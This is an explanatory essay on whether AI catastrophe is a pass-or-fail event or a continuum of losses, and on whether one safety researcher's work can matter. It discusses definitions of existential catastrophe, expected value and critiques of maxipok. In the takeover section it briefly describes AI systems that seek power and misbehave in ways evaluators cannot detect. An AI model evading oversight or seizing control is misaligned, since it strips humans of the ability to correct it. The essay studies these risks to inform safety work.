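# Is AI Catastrophe One Pass-or-Fail Event or a Continuum of Losses, and Can One Person's Safety Work Make a Difference?

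## What it means for a catastrophe to be all-or-nothing

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. People in the field worry most about very large harms, above all from AI systems that humans can no longer control, but they disagree about whether such a catastrophe would be all-or-nothing. Some writers describe a single test that humanity passes or fails. Others describe losses that come in degrees, or a long series of separate dangers that could each go well or badly. The disagreement matters to anyone thinking of joining the field because it seems to affect whether one person's work can change anything.

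A researcher might test AI models for signs that they deceive their users. If AI will either take over the world or not, she may reason, then her tests matter only if they prevent a takeover, and she can hardly believe that they will. If the loss comes in degrees, her prospects look better, because her tests might leave the future slightly less damaged. So she would like to know whether an AI catastrophe is all-or-nothing or a matter of degree.

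People in her position have tried to calculate an answer. In *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a first-year university student choosing a career tries to work out how much good one more safety researcher does. The student found that nobody had measured how much research lowers the danger, and had to guess. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* calculates how much each hour of work matters by assuming an effect for the whole field and dividing it by the number of researchers. In the pessimistic version, 10,000 people work for 20 years and have a 1% chance of reducing the risk by 1%. In the best guess, 2,500 people work for five years and have a 50% chance of reducing it by 5%. Saving one life takes about a year of work under the pessimistic figures and five minutes under the best guess. These results differ by a factor of about 25,000, of which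 the guess about the whole field's effect accounts for a factor of 250. The division also assumes that every researcher contributes equally to the joint result, while the researcher in the example doubts that she contributes at all.

### Takeover, disempowerment and expected value

*AI takeover* means that AI systems which do not share human values come to govern the world against human wishes. The usual argument for taking this seriously is that many advanced systems will probably act towards goals, and those whose goals conflict with human interests may prefer a world that they fully control (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025). Developers now rely on human evaluators to spot and penalise bad behaviour, but this works less well as systems become able to misbehave in ways that people cannot notice or understand. The philosopher Adam Bales explains in *AI Takeover and Human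 Disempowerment* that systems with very different goals could all have reason to acquire money, resources and technology, because these help with almost any goal. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, but he thinks the possibility deserves study.

*Disempowerment* is a broader idea than takeover, and means that humans lose some or all of their influence over their future, suddenly or slowly. Takeover is one way this could happen. Bales also mentions that a small group of people might use AI to seize power over everyone else, or that AI might spread into so many areas of life that people no longer understand the world well enough to steer it. He distinguishes three kinds of loss that a takeover could involve: domination, where AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, where people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives; and disenfranchisement, where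 humanity as a species loses its say in where civilisation goes. He defines disenfranchisement as a matter of degree, so humanity can be somewhat or almost entirely disenfranchised.

The *expected value* of an uncertain prospect is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying £50, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of £5. The idea is useful here because people must choose what to work on before they know how things will turn out. It is also part of the definition of an *existential catastrophe*, which is an event that destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, whether or not humanity goes extinct.

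### The inefficacy problem

The researcher's worry has a long history outside AI. Philosophers have discussed it for decades in connection with voting, shopping and pollution, and many call it the *inefficacy problem*. The philosopher Julia Nefsky (Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*) gives two conditions for it. The problem arises for a choice when:

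1. serious harm could be avoided or reduced if enough people made that choice, and
2. one person's making it, on any given occasion, does not seem to make a difference.

Her everyday example is the trip to work. If enough people gave up driving, climate change would do less harm, yet it is hard to believe that one commuter taking the bus this morning will reduce that harm. Even a commuter who cares a great deal about the climate may ask what the bus ride achieves. This problem arises even though climate harm comes in degrees, so the researcher cannot assume that a catastrophe that also came in degrees would settle her doubts.

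The word "seem" in the second condition keeps the conditions neutral between two responses to the problem. Some philosophers argue that single acts do make a difference, or at least might, despite appearances. Others accept that single acts make no difference and look for a different reason to act.

Nefsky also distinguishes the problem from one in which the outcome is already settled. She borrows a case from Derek Parfit, the British moral philosopher, in which ten thousand people each have a pint of water and ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in the desert. The people can pour their pints into a cart, which will carry the water out and share it equally. One pint gives each man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, which seems too little for anyone to feel. How much relief the men get is still open, because it depends on what people pour in. If a machine will fill the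 cart to the brim regardless, Nefsky calls the case closed, because the men will get full relief whatever anyone does. She thinks people have more reason to give, or a stronger one, in the open case.

AI could be a closed case too. If takeover were certain whatever anyone did, or if safety were guaranteed, the researcher's work would be pointless however large her contribution was. Her question is an inefficacy problem only if safety work as a whole can still change what happens, an assumption some people reject.

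### Three things "binary" can mean

People who call AI catastrophe binary, or all-or-nothing, may be talking about how good the possible outcomes are, how often the danger comes, or how the outcome responds to effort. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

The value of possible futures might fall into two clusters, one near zero and one very high, with almost nothing in between, or it might spread over the whole range. *Dichotomy* is MacAskill and Assadi's name, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), for the view that there are two such clusters and that no action available to us can move the future out of them. They take the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if their value varies continuously.

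Whether Dichotomy is true affects what people should work on. Suppose existential catastrophe has a value of 0 and the best possible future has a value of 100. If humanity has a 75% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and a future without one would be worth 60 on average, the expected value is 0.75 × 60, or 45. Raising the chance of avoiding catastrophe to 80% increases the expected value to 48, and so does improving the average future without catastrophe from 60 to 64. If Dichotomy is true, the second kind of improvement is almost impossible, so people who want to help the long-term future should concentrate on preventing catastrophe.

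The danger from AI might come once or repeatedly. Many people who work on AI alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, say that humanity must succeed on the "first critical try", with no chance to learn from failure. Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* examines this claim and ties it to the first moment, if one ever comes, when AI systems could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. On another view, every new system a company releases carries its own risk, and no single release decides everything. A person who drives to work for forty years runs this second kind of risk, because the small dangers of each trip add up.

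**Response to effort.** As the total amount of safety work grows, the outcome or its probability might stay the same up to some point and then change all at once, or it might improve a little with each addition. Nefsky uses the philosopher Shelly Kagan's distinction between the stuff that people add to and the result that matters morally. The response to effort is the relation between the two. In Parfit's case, people add water to a cart, and what matters is the men's thirst. In AI safety, people add tests, training methods and rules, and what matters is how the future goes.

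Steps can fall in very different places. *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, by Hindriks, describes three nurses who each have a different medicine for a patient who will survive only if all three give theirs. It also describes people who drive gas-guzzling cars for fun and cause harm that will shrink only if most of them stop. Hindriks treats both as cases in which the joint result is morally significant and an isolated contribution is not, since one nurse or one driver acting alone would not change the outcome. But once two nurses have given their medicines, the third decides whether the patient lives, while a driver who stops when nearly everyone else carries on still doesn't reduce the harm. So Hindriks's description covers some cases in which a person clearly can make a difference, given what the others do, and Nefsky's second condition does not hold in those cases.

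The three questions can have different answers in the same situation. A dam, for example, either holds or bursts, and a burst is far worse for the town below. The value at stake is all-or-nothing, but engineers can still lower the chance of a burst gradually, with each crack they seal.

A fishery can decline gradually and still pass a threshold beyond which it cannot be saved. Boats take slightly more fish each year than the stock replaces, so catches shrink and crews earn a little less every season, and nobody could name the day of the catastrophe. At some point, too few fish remain to breed, and the stock will not recover even if all the boats stay in harbour. Human influence over AI might fade in a similar way, through many small losses that people could reverse, followed by one that they could not.

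A single event can also have a wide range of results. Two countries may settle their border for good in one treaty, and the line could fall almost anywhere between their first demands. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes possible events of this kind, including decisions about who may settle space and what legal rights digital beings will have. Such decisions might produce *lock-in*, a state of values, institutions or power that civilisation is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Each decision could be made only once and still have a result anywhere from very good to very bad.

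On the *pass-or-fail picture* of AI risk, there is one event with two outcomes of very different value, which answers two of the three questions. The *graded picture* is only about value, and allows for many sizes of loss between none and total. The *repeated-risk picture* is about timing. None of these pictures covers how the danger responds to effort. The researcher first reasoned from a claim about value, that AI either takes over or does not, to a claim about response, that her tests do nothing unless they decide the outcome. The dam example shows that she needs a further argument to infer the second claim from the first.

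### A model with 10,000 contributors

A simple model makes it easier to test such arguments. Suppose that 10,000 people work on AI safety, that each contributes the same amount, and that together they lower the risk of existential catastrophe from 20% to 10%. In the simplest version, the danger arises only once and ends either in catastrophe or in a good future of fixed value.

Let *r*(*n*) be the risk when *n* people contribute. The effect of the *n*th person is *r*(*n* − 1) − *r*(*n*), the risk without her minus the risk with her. The model sets *r*(0) at 20% and *r*(10,000) at 10%, but doesn't specify the values in between. The risk might fall in a straight line, stay at 20% until some particular person joins and then drop at once to 10%, or fall quickly at first and more slowly later, as the easy problems run out.

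*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses a similar set-up, counting in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. In one of its models, existential risk falls in a straight line by ten percentage points as the field grows from 350 people to 10,000, so each additional career averts about 10 microdooms. Another model, with diminishing returns, gives 49. The paper calls the models extremely naive and says they assume a risk from AI above 20%.

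The figures in the 10,000-person model are only illustrative, though its probabilities are not far from those some people in the industry give publicly. In September 2026, a senior researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. That estimate covers only human extinction, whereas the model's 20% and 10% cover every kind of existential catastrophe. The size of the workforce is also invented. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* puts the present field at one or two thousand people.

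The assumption that everyone contributes equally is also a simplification. In a third version of the *Microdooms* calculation, a tenth of the people account for 90% of the impact. Some work may even do harm. One commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* believes that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. The model leaves out these differences to isolate the inefficacy problem. The 10,000 people contribute equally and their combined work is useful, but each can still ask what would change if she stayed at home.

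## Where the line for "existential catastrophe" is drawn

In the 10,000-person model, an existential catastrophe either happens or does not, and the contributors can only change its probability. But the definition of the term depends on the loss of a "large fraction" of expected value, so somebody has to decide what fraction counts as large. Philosophers have been revising the definition for more than two decades, and the later versions make this decision easier to see.

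### From lost potential to lost expected value

Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gives the most often quoted definition. An existential risk threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He derives this definition from a chart that classifies risks by scope and severity. Scope runs from harm to a single person up to harm to nearly all future generations. Severity runs from barely noticeable to "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Existential risks are highest on both scales.

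Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. Humanity might also survive without ever fully developing its technology, or develop it and build a dismal society that nobody can repair, or reach a good position and then ruin it. But some societies are more dismal than others, and Bostrom gives no figure for how bad one must be to count.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He deliberately left the threshold vague, adding only that very little potential remains after an existential catastrophe. In a guide to these definitions, the research organisation Convergence Analysis worries that readers will take "destruction" to mean complete destruction, and prefers "destruction of the vast majority" of that potential. It calls smaller lasting losses "non-existential trajectory changes" and warns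 that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant.

A vague threshold causes trouble in cases like one from Cotton-Barratt and Ord's *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), in which a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and humanity has only a slight chance of ever escaping. If this is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out the sort of event that people want to prevent. But if it is one and humanity then escapes, the loss was not permanent. They conclude that "potential isn't binary" and propose defining existential catastrophe in terms of expected value. The regime's arrival then counts, even if humanity later escapes, because it makes a good future much less likely.

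The philosopher Hilary Greaves compares this proposal with its rivals in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). Defining existential catastrophe as extinction would give the sharpest line, although she has to add "premature", since the universe will not support life forever. But this definition leaves out a nuclear war whose survivors never rise above subsistence, and a permanent dictatorship under which most people live badly. It would also include an AI replacing humanity and going on to create vast numbers of flourishing beings, which Greaves thinks need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view.

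Another option is to define an existential catastrophe as an event that actually causes the loss of most of the future's value. Nobody could then be sure at the time whether a catastrophe had happened, because a dictatorship that looked permanent might fall. The definition would also include some innocent events. Helping a stranger across the road might change who meets whom and which children are born, and one of those children's descendants might become a permanent world dictator. Greaves finds it a little strange to call the helpful act an existential catastrophe, though she doesn't consider this a decisive objection. A definition based on expected value avoids the problem, because the helper has no reason to expect that the act will lead to a dictatorship.

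Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe in terms of humanity's potential. If potential means the best future still possible, it hardly ever falls, since some minute chance of recovery nearly always remains. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of collapse, for example, would leave it untouched. Potential could also mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, but this leaves out the very reason a permanent dictatorship is frightening, which is that people will not act that way. Greaves concludes that, on any sensible reading, a loss of potential is a loss of expected value.

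### The threshold α

Greaves writes the condition as an inequality. Let *V* be the value of the future, *C* the event in question, and *X* the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. In slightly simplified notation, *C* is an existential catastrophe if

*E*(*V*) − *E*(*V* | *C*) > α × [*E*(*V*) − *E*(*V* | *X*)]

The left side is the fall in expected value if *C* happens. The bracket on the right is the value of humanity's future, measured by what extinction would take away. *C* is an existential catastrophe if the fall is more than the fraction α of that value. Greaves says that the value of α is "somewhat vague or arbitrary", which she thinks is appropriate because the concept is vague in the same way. She suggests 90%, but says 50% would also be reasonable.

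Suppose the future has an expected value of 100, with extinction at 0, and some event would reduce that expected value to 40. The event removes 60% of the expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe if α is 0.5 but not if α is 0.9. With α at 0.5, events that remove 51% and 99% both count as existential catastrophes, but an event that removes 49% does not.

The inequality also compares each loss with what is left at the time, so a small loss can qualify if little value remains. In the example of the dictatorship with a 1% chance of collapse, suppose that living under it forever would be worth no more than extinction. Its arrival cuts expected value from 100 to 1. If the dictators later remove that chance of collapse, expected value falls from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that a case like this contains two existential catastrophes, since each event destroys most of what remained.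 The first loss is 99 times as large as the second, so even a count of existential catastrophes would be a poor guide to how much value humanity had lost.

### A catastrophe and its discovery

Greaves shows another flaw in the inequality with a case called *Secret Lock-in*. A dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance forms, and people reasonably hope it will win. In fact the dictators have powerful AI that makes their rule permanent, but only their inner circle knows. Humanity might keep hoping for a recovery for the rest of its existence, even though recovery is impossible.

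Now suppose people discover that the dictatorship is permanent. Before the discovery, their evidence gave the resistance an 80% chance of success. If a free future is worth 100 and a permanent dictatorship is worth 0, the discovery lowers the expected value from 80 to 0. This satisfies the inequality for any α below 1, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe, even though it only revealed a harm that began when the permanent dictatorship took over.

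The mistake comes from the term *E*(*V* | *C*), which is the value people should expect after learning that *C* has happened. Greaves prefers counterfactual imaging, which considers what would follow if *C* happened while holding fixed everything *C* does not cause. Finding evidence of a permanent dictatorship does not make the dictatorship permanent, so under imaging the resistance still has its 80% chance, and in most of the imagined worlds the evidence is misleading. Expected value therefore stays at 80, and the discovery is not a catastrophe.

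A seemingly simpler definition, which counts any large enough fall in people's expectations over time as a catastrophe, can miss important cases. Extinction would leave nobody to revise their expectations, and *Secret Lock-in* could run its whole course without anyone outside the inner circle losing hope. Greaves also considers using objective chances, the kind President Kennedy had in mind when he put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis "somewhere between one out of three and even". The chance that a dictatorship will last can be close to 1 whatever anyone believes. She still leans towards imaging, because the world can be described at many levels, from chemistry to politics, and it is unclear which level should supply the chances.

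The researcher who tests AI models for deception might discover that a system already has power over the world that nobody can take away. Her test would not have caused that loss, which might have happened years earlier without anyone noticing.

### How the line moves the numbers

Estimates of AI risk vary widely with the outcome being estimated, even when one person makes them. Paul Christiano helped invent the training of AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in 2026. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* sets out his estimates from 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans would die within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in that period at 46%.

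The figures overlap. The 20% for deaths consists of 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. The 46% combines the 22% for takeover, those same 9 points, and another 15 for other kinds of damage, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. Christiano said all of these were rough guesses that changed from day to day. Still, he could have given "the risk from AI" as either 20% or 46% without changing his mind, depending on which outcomes he counted.

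To see how α affects such figures, let a future that avoids all this damage be worth 100 and extinction 0. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover would leave a future worth 5 and the other kinds of damage would leave one worth 20. The expected value today is then about 60.

| Outcome | Probability | Value left | Share of today's expected value removed | Catastrophe if α = 0.5? | Catastrophe if α = 0.9? |
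|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 5 | 92% | Yes | Yes |
| Most people die without a takeover | 9% | 20 | 67% | Yes | No |
| Other irreversible damage | 15% | 20 | 67% | Yes | No |
| None of these | 54% | 100 | None | No | No |

The risk of existential catastrophe is 46% when α is 0.5 and 22% when α is 0.9, even though the forecasts and the expected value of the future are the same in both cases.

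Some useful work would not change either figure, so judging it only by its effect on existential risk would miss its value. If a project made each of the two middle outcomes leave a future worth 30 instead of 20, expected value would rise by 2.4, about as much as if the project had turned two and a half percentage points of takeover risk into a good future. But the middle outcomes would still remove just over half of expected value, so the risk of existential catastrophe would stay at 46% by one line and 22% by the other.

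Christiano's more recent statements are about takeover, which he defines by who holds power, not by how much value is lost. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, he described AI systems that pursue goals and "call the shots". He said ordinary people, or even a president, could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military (Wells (2026), in *Driverless*). He called the risk of such a takeover within three years high, and "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible. In an interview later that month, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*).

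These figures are hard to compare with his 22% from 2023, which had no such deadline and took account of efforts to prevent a takeover. Turning these figures into a probability of existential catastrophe also requires a judgement about how much value a takeover would destroy. Christiano thinks a takeover would be terrible even if people survived it, because it would end human self-determination.

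### Is 90% of the value a success?

People who study these risks do not agree even roughly on where the line falls. One survey asked AI safety researchers how likely it was that the future would be "drastically less" valuable than it could have been, and its readers disagreed about what "drastically" meant. One reader thought some people who care about the long-term future would consider securing 90% of its possible value more or less a victory. The survey's author agreed that it would be a win, because humanity would have escaped several grave dangers, but would also call the loss of the other 10% an existential catastrophe. Another reader took the usual meaning to be that at most a tenth of the value remains.

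All of them would prefer a future with 90% of its possible value to one with 40%, and none of them thought that smaller losses were harmless. They disagreed about which losses count as existential catastrophes. A 10% loss would not count under either of Greaves's values for α, and it is a stretch to call a tenth "a large fraction". The survey's author drew the line so low for a practical reason, finding it more useful to distinguish a 40% loss from a 0.4% loss than from a 90% loss.

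Where the line is drawn matters when people use the term to decide what to do. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called *maxipok*: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* tests the rule on a world in which terrorists could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce this century's risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarian rule would permanently make the future 5% less valuable. If a free future is worth 100, expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. A person who followed maxipok would still choose the government, because a 5% loss is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

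Defenders of the rule can reply that a rough line works well enough if few real outcomes fall near it. The survey's author similarly argued that whether the threshold is 50% or 80% hardly matters to someone who thinks a failure with advanced AI would nearly always cost at least 98% of the future's value. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter statement of the case against the rule, adds that no rule of thumb is always right, and that the fair test is how often it does better than other rules. The same commenter suspects that most lasting changes for the worse would leave a future less than 10% as good as it could have been. Another commenter thinks rival governments could agree much more easily on not ending the world than on which values should shape it.

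These are good reasons to keep the term if the commenter is right about where outcomes fall, but the definition is not evidence for that. Suppose the possible losses were spread evenly between nothing and everything. Half of them would be existential catastrophes with α at 0.5, and a tenth would be with α at 0.9. If every loss were instead either below 2% or above 98%, the same events would count at both values of α. The term makes sense in either case, so anyone who believes that losses cluster at the two extremes needs evidence about how civilisations develop and what makes a future valuable.

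## Is the value of the future close to all or nothing?

Bostrom gave a reason to expect most futures to be either very good or very bad, and his rule of thumb, maxipok, relies on it. An early version of the rule, from 2003, was for utilitarians who add up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live and who have no special dislike of risk. He told them to make minimising existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". Maxipok extends similar advice to anyone acting out of impersonal concern for the good of all. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi grant that the long-term future may matter most, but they reject the rule because they think people can improve that future in ways other than preventing catastrophe.

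### Two ways to improve the future

MacAskill and Assadi compare each action with a baseline in which a person simply wastes the time or money. Let P_b be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe in the baseline, and K_b the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. P_x and K_x are the same two quantities if the person takes action x. If a catastrophe is worth 0, the action raises expected value by

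(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The first term is the action's *existential impact*, the gain from making a catastrophe less likely. The second is its *trajectory impact*, the gain from making a future without catastrophe better.

The two terms have opposite signs in the case of the authoritarian world government from the previous section, called *Strong World Government*. There, P_b is 0.99, P_x is 1, K_b is 100 and K_x is 95. The government's existential impact is 0.01 × 100, or +1, and its trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100), or −5. Someone who follows maxipok considers only the existential impact, and so misses the net loss of 4 points. The two impacts would cancel out if the government removed a 5% risk instead of a 1% risk, or if its rule made the future only 1% worse.

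One such case doesn't refute a rule of thumb, so MacAskill and Assadi test a more precise claim. They ask whether, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, every action that is near the best overall is also near the best on existential impact alone. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

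Dichotomy would make this claim true, given two assumptions that they don't dispute: people can change the chance of landing in the bad cluster, and differences within each cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the clusters. The trajectory term would then always be small. But a permanent dictator could want anything from the best possible world to the worst, and could presumably get it. Anyone who believes in Dichotomy therefore has to explain why the futures in between are so unlikely.

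### Would good societies become the best ones?

Bostrom's explanation was that many good enough civilisations would "asymptote to the optimal track", coming ever closer to the best possible society. MacAskill and Assadi liken this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. On this view, a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value will eventually achieve 90% or more, perhaps because its people keep working out what is right and acting on it.

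A permanent dictator could easily be an exception. The dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or might avoid learning it for fear of being persuaded. Freer societies might also get morality wrong, or be constrained by earlier decisions.

A more careful version of the argument starts from wealth. People tire of spending on themselves, since a tenth house adds less than the first, but they may not tire of doing good in the same way. Suppose that once a woman has spent *x* pounds on herself, the next pound is worth 1/*x* to her, while a pound given to a moral cause is always worth 1/1,000. She'll spend her first £1,000 on herself and everything after that on the cause. With £2,000 she gives away half, and with £1 million she gives away 99.9%, although her moral concern is no stronger. If future people are vastly richer than we are, even a weak wish to do good might determine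 how they use nearly everything they own.

MacAskill and Assadi doubt that this leads to the best future. Some selfish wants have no limit, such as the wish to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. Many people might each want to be the richest person alive, and no amount of wealth could satisfy them all. Moral motives don't guarantee good results either, because a rich civilisation could devote itself to building endless temples to its god.

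In the online discussion of the paper, one commenter defended convergence in a different way. Some people want to do whatever is right, without being sure what that is. If they share all their evidence and reasoning, their opinions should converge, and so should the societies they build. Dichotomy could hold even if they settled on a society short of the best, provided that nearly all survivors settled on the same one. The commenter admitted that this works only for people with that open-ended motive. If one person wants to help chickens and another wants to help cows, they can share everything they know and still disagree. The argument therefore depends on who holds power in the future and why they want it, which a lasting dictatorship would change.

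### Is there a limit to how good things can get?

Near-best futures might also be common because they are easy to reach. In one possible future, a hundred billion people are all wonderfully happy, free to live as they like, at peace, and surrounded by restored nature. Few of us would trade that future for a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. This suggests that such a world already has a good share of all possible value.

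MacAskill and Assadi express the idea by adding up everyone's wellbeing and applying a function that always rises but never exceeds some limit. One such function is tanh, which is almost a straight line near zero and flattens out just below 1. Suppose that, in some unit, humanity's total wellbeing is 0.01 if it dies out soon, 3 if it builds a decent civilisation and 30 if it builds a magnificent one. Applying tanh gives values of 0.01, 0.995 and almost exactly 1. The magnificent civilisation contains ten times as much wellbeing as the decent one but is only half a percent better, so both fall in the top cluster.

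A limit on value also helps with some old puzzles about tiny probabilities. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it comes up heads, and the prize doubles with each toss. The expected prize is infinite, so a person who maximises it should pay any price to play, which seems absurd. If no prize can be worth more than some fixed amount, there is also a limit on what a player should pay.

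But Dichotomy requires the limit to fall in a narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it, but high enough that humanity isn't already so close that survival would add little. A limit also makes the value of an act today depend on how much wellbeing exists elsewhere, including in ancient Egypt and on distant planets. And if the universe already contains a vast population, humans can't change the total by much. The curve is nearly straight over such a small change, so a person who believes in the limit should make nearly the same choices as one who does not.

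The limit is harder to accept for very bad futures. MacAskill and Assadi imagine the resources of the solar system supporting huge numbers of beings in excruciating pain for very long lives. A hell ten times as large seems many times worse, perhaps ten times, and a larger one is always possible. So there seems to be no limit to how bad a future can be, even if there is a limit to how good it can be. Very bad futures could then differ enormously in how bad they are, and making one of them less bad could be among the most valuable things anyone could do.

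This asymmetry might even make survival a bad bet. Humans or their successors could in principle reach about 10²² star systems. If a happy civilisation around one star is close to the upper limit on value, a hell that used every star could be more than 10²² times as bad as that civilisation is good. Even a one-in-10²² chance of such a hell would then outweigh everything good about surviving, and maxipok would be the wrong rule for a different reason.

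One commenter thought vast hells very unlikely unless somebody created the suffering deliberately as a threat, because people who found their lives unbearable could end them. That may be right, but even a minuscule probability is enough for the calculation. A better defence would be to deny that a hell's badness keeps growing in proportion to its size, though it is hard to see why the badness of suffering should have a limit.

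### Are the best uses of resources vastly better than the rest?

The remaining argument is that some uses of matter and energy may produce far more value than almost any others. It does not require societies to converge or value to have a limit. MacAskill and Assadi call the best use of matter and energy "valorium". If pleasure is the only good, valorium might be whatever kind of computer generates the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation that does anything other than fill the stars with valorium would achieve almost no value compared with one that does.

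They call the underlying claim *Extremity of the Best*. In its exact form, it divides the likely uses of resources that do some good into two groups: those within 10% of the most efficient likely use, and the rest. The claim is that the second group produces, on average, less than a thousandth as much value per unit of resources as the first.

Whether the value of the future is close to all or nothing depends on what future people are likely to do, not on how many possible arrangements of matter are valuable. Almost every arrangement is worthless, but almost every arrangement also fails to be a car, and people still make cars because they set out to. Future people will presumably be trying to make something that they value.

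Human experience gives mixed evidence about how much better some good things are than others. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky wrote similarly about the moments of happiness that came with his epilepsy. In one survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That suggests a wide spread, but a factor of two is far smaller than a factor of a thousand.

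Evidence from the senses suggests a narrower spread. The felt brightness of a light or heaviness of a weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical input, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Some evidence suggests that pleasure does too. MacAskill and Assadi think both patterns could hold at once. For example, a second scoop of ice cream may add little to the first, while holding a newborn child may still be far better than any amount of ice cream.

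They also offer a choice between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of one's life and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad. Most people would probably take the guarantee, or at least hesitate, which suggests they do not believe that the best possible experience is over a thousand times better than the best they have known. But people may just lack imagination. Natural selection would have favored making pain stronger than joy, because an animal can lose all its chances of having offspring within minutes but cannot gain nearly as much that quickly. Minds designed differently might have joys as intense as our worst pains.

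MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about Extremity of the Best, which seems fair because there is little evidence about minds that nobody has built. They reject the step from it to Dichotomy because a civilisation can divide its resources among different uses.

### A divided future

Suppose different groups settle different parts of space, and those who want to produce valorium control 30% of it. If every other use of space produces a thousandth as much value, the future achieves 30.07% of its possible value. At 40% control, it achieves 40.06%. Under Extremity of the Best, the value of the future therefore depends almost entirely on that share, which could be anything from none to all. Resources could be split in the same way within a single group, or within one person's budget, if people spend part of their wealth on themselves and part on doing good.

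MacAskill and Assadi think people could affect this division in advance. If people with better moral views had slightly more influence when space settlement began, the long-term future would be slightly better in expectation. An improvement that small would not count as preventing an existential catastrophe.

Dividing the stars among groups weakens Dichotomy less if value has an upper limit, because even a modest share might then be enough to get close to that limit. But this holds only if the other groups do not use their shares to cause suffering.

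One commenter thought division might support Dichotomy. If 100,000 separate territories each had an independent 30% chance of turning out well, the share that did would almost always be within half a percentage point of 30%. Every future that reached this division would then be worth about the same, so the most useful thing to do would be to make sure humanity reached it.

The coin-toss comparison assumes that the territories turn out independently. They would more likely share a history, since a few countries or companies might do most of the settling under one set of rules. Early decisions could then raise or lower the chance of success in all the territories at once, which would change the total. MacAskill and Assadi's argument is more convincing here, though less so if there are very many groups and they differ greatly from the start.

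### Averaging over theories

These arguments leave a great deal of uncertainty, which *Against Maxipok* describes as perhaps the deepest problem for Dichotomy. If some plausible theories put futures into two clusters and others spread them evenly, the average of those theories has plenty of probability in the middle. A person who isn't sure that Dichotomy is true should therefore act as if it were false.

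The longer paper admits that this argument overlooks the possibility that more might be at stake if one theory is true than if another is. Suppose a person gives equal credence to two theories and thinks humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. A future without catastrophe is worth 100 if Dichotomy is true and 50 on average if values are spread out. One project raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe to 81%. Another doesn't change that chance but raises the average value of a future without catastrophe from 50 to 55 if values are spread out, and does nothing if Dichotomy is true.

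| Value of the good cluster if Dichotomy is true | Expected gain from preventing catastrophe | Expected gain from improving surviving futures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 50.25 | 2 |

In the first row, improving surviving futures is more valuable than preventing catastrophe, as the simple argument implies. In the second row, the person is no more confident in Dichotomy than before but thinks the best futures would be 100 times as good if it were true. Preventing catastrophe is then about 25 times as valuable as improving surviving futures, and maxipok is good advice even for someone who thinks there is only an even chance that the theory behind it is true.

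Which row is right depends on how to compare amounts of value between moral theories, and philosophers have no agreed method. MacAskill and Assadi try several. One treats the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes as equally large on every theory, and another does the same for the gap between the best outcome and one worth nothing. A third makes the spread of values equal across theories, and a fourth gives a small everyday difference, such as whether someone stubs a toe today, the same value on every theory. None of these methods makes the best futures better on the view that value has a limit. The last two raise the stakes for Extremity of the Best, because valorium is worth vastly more compared with a stubbed toe on that theory than on the others.

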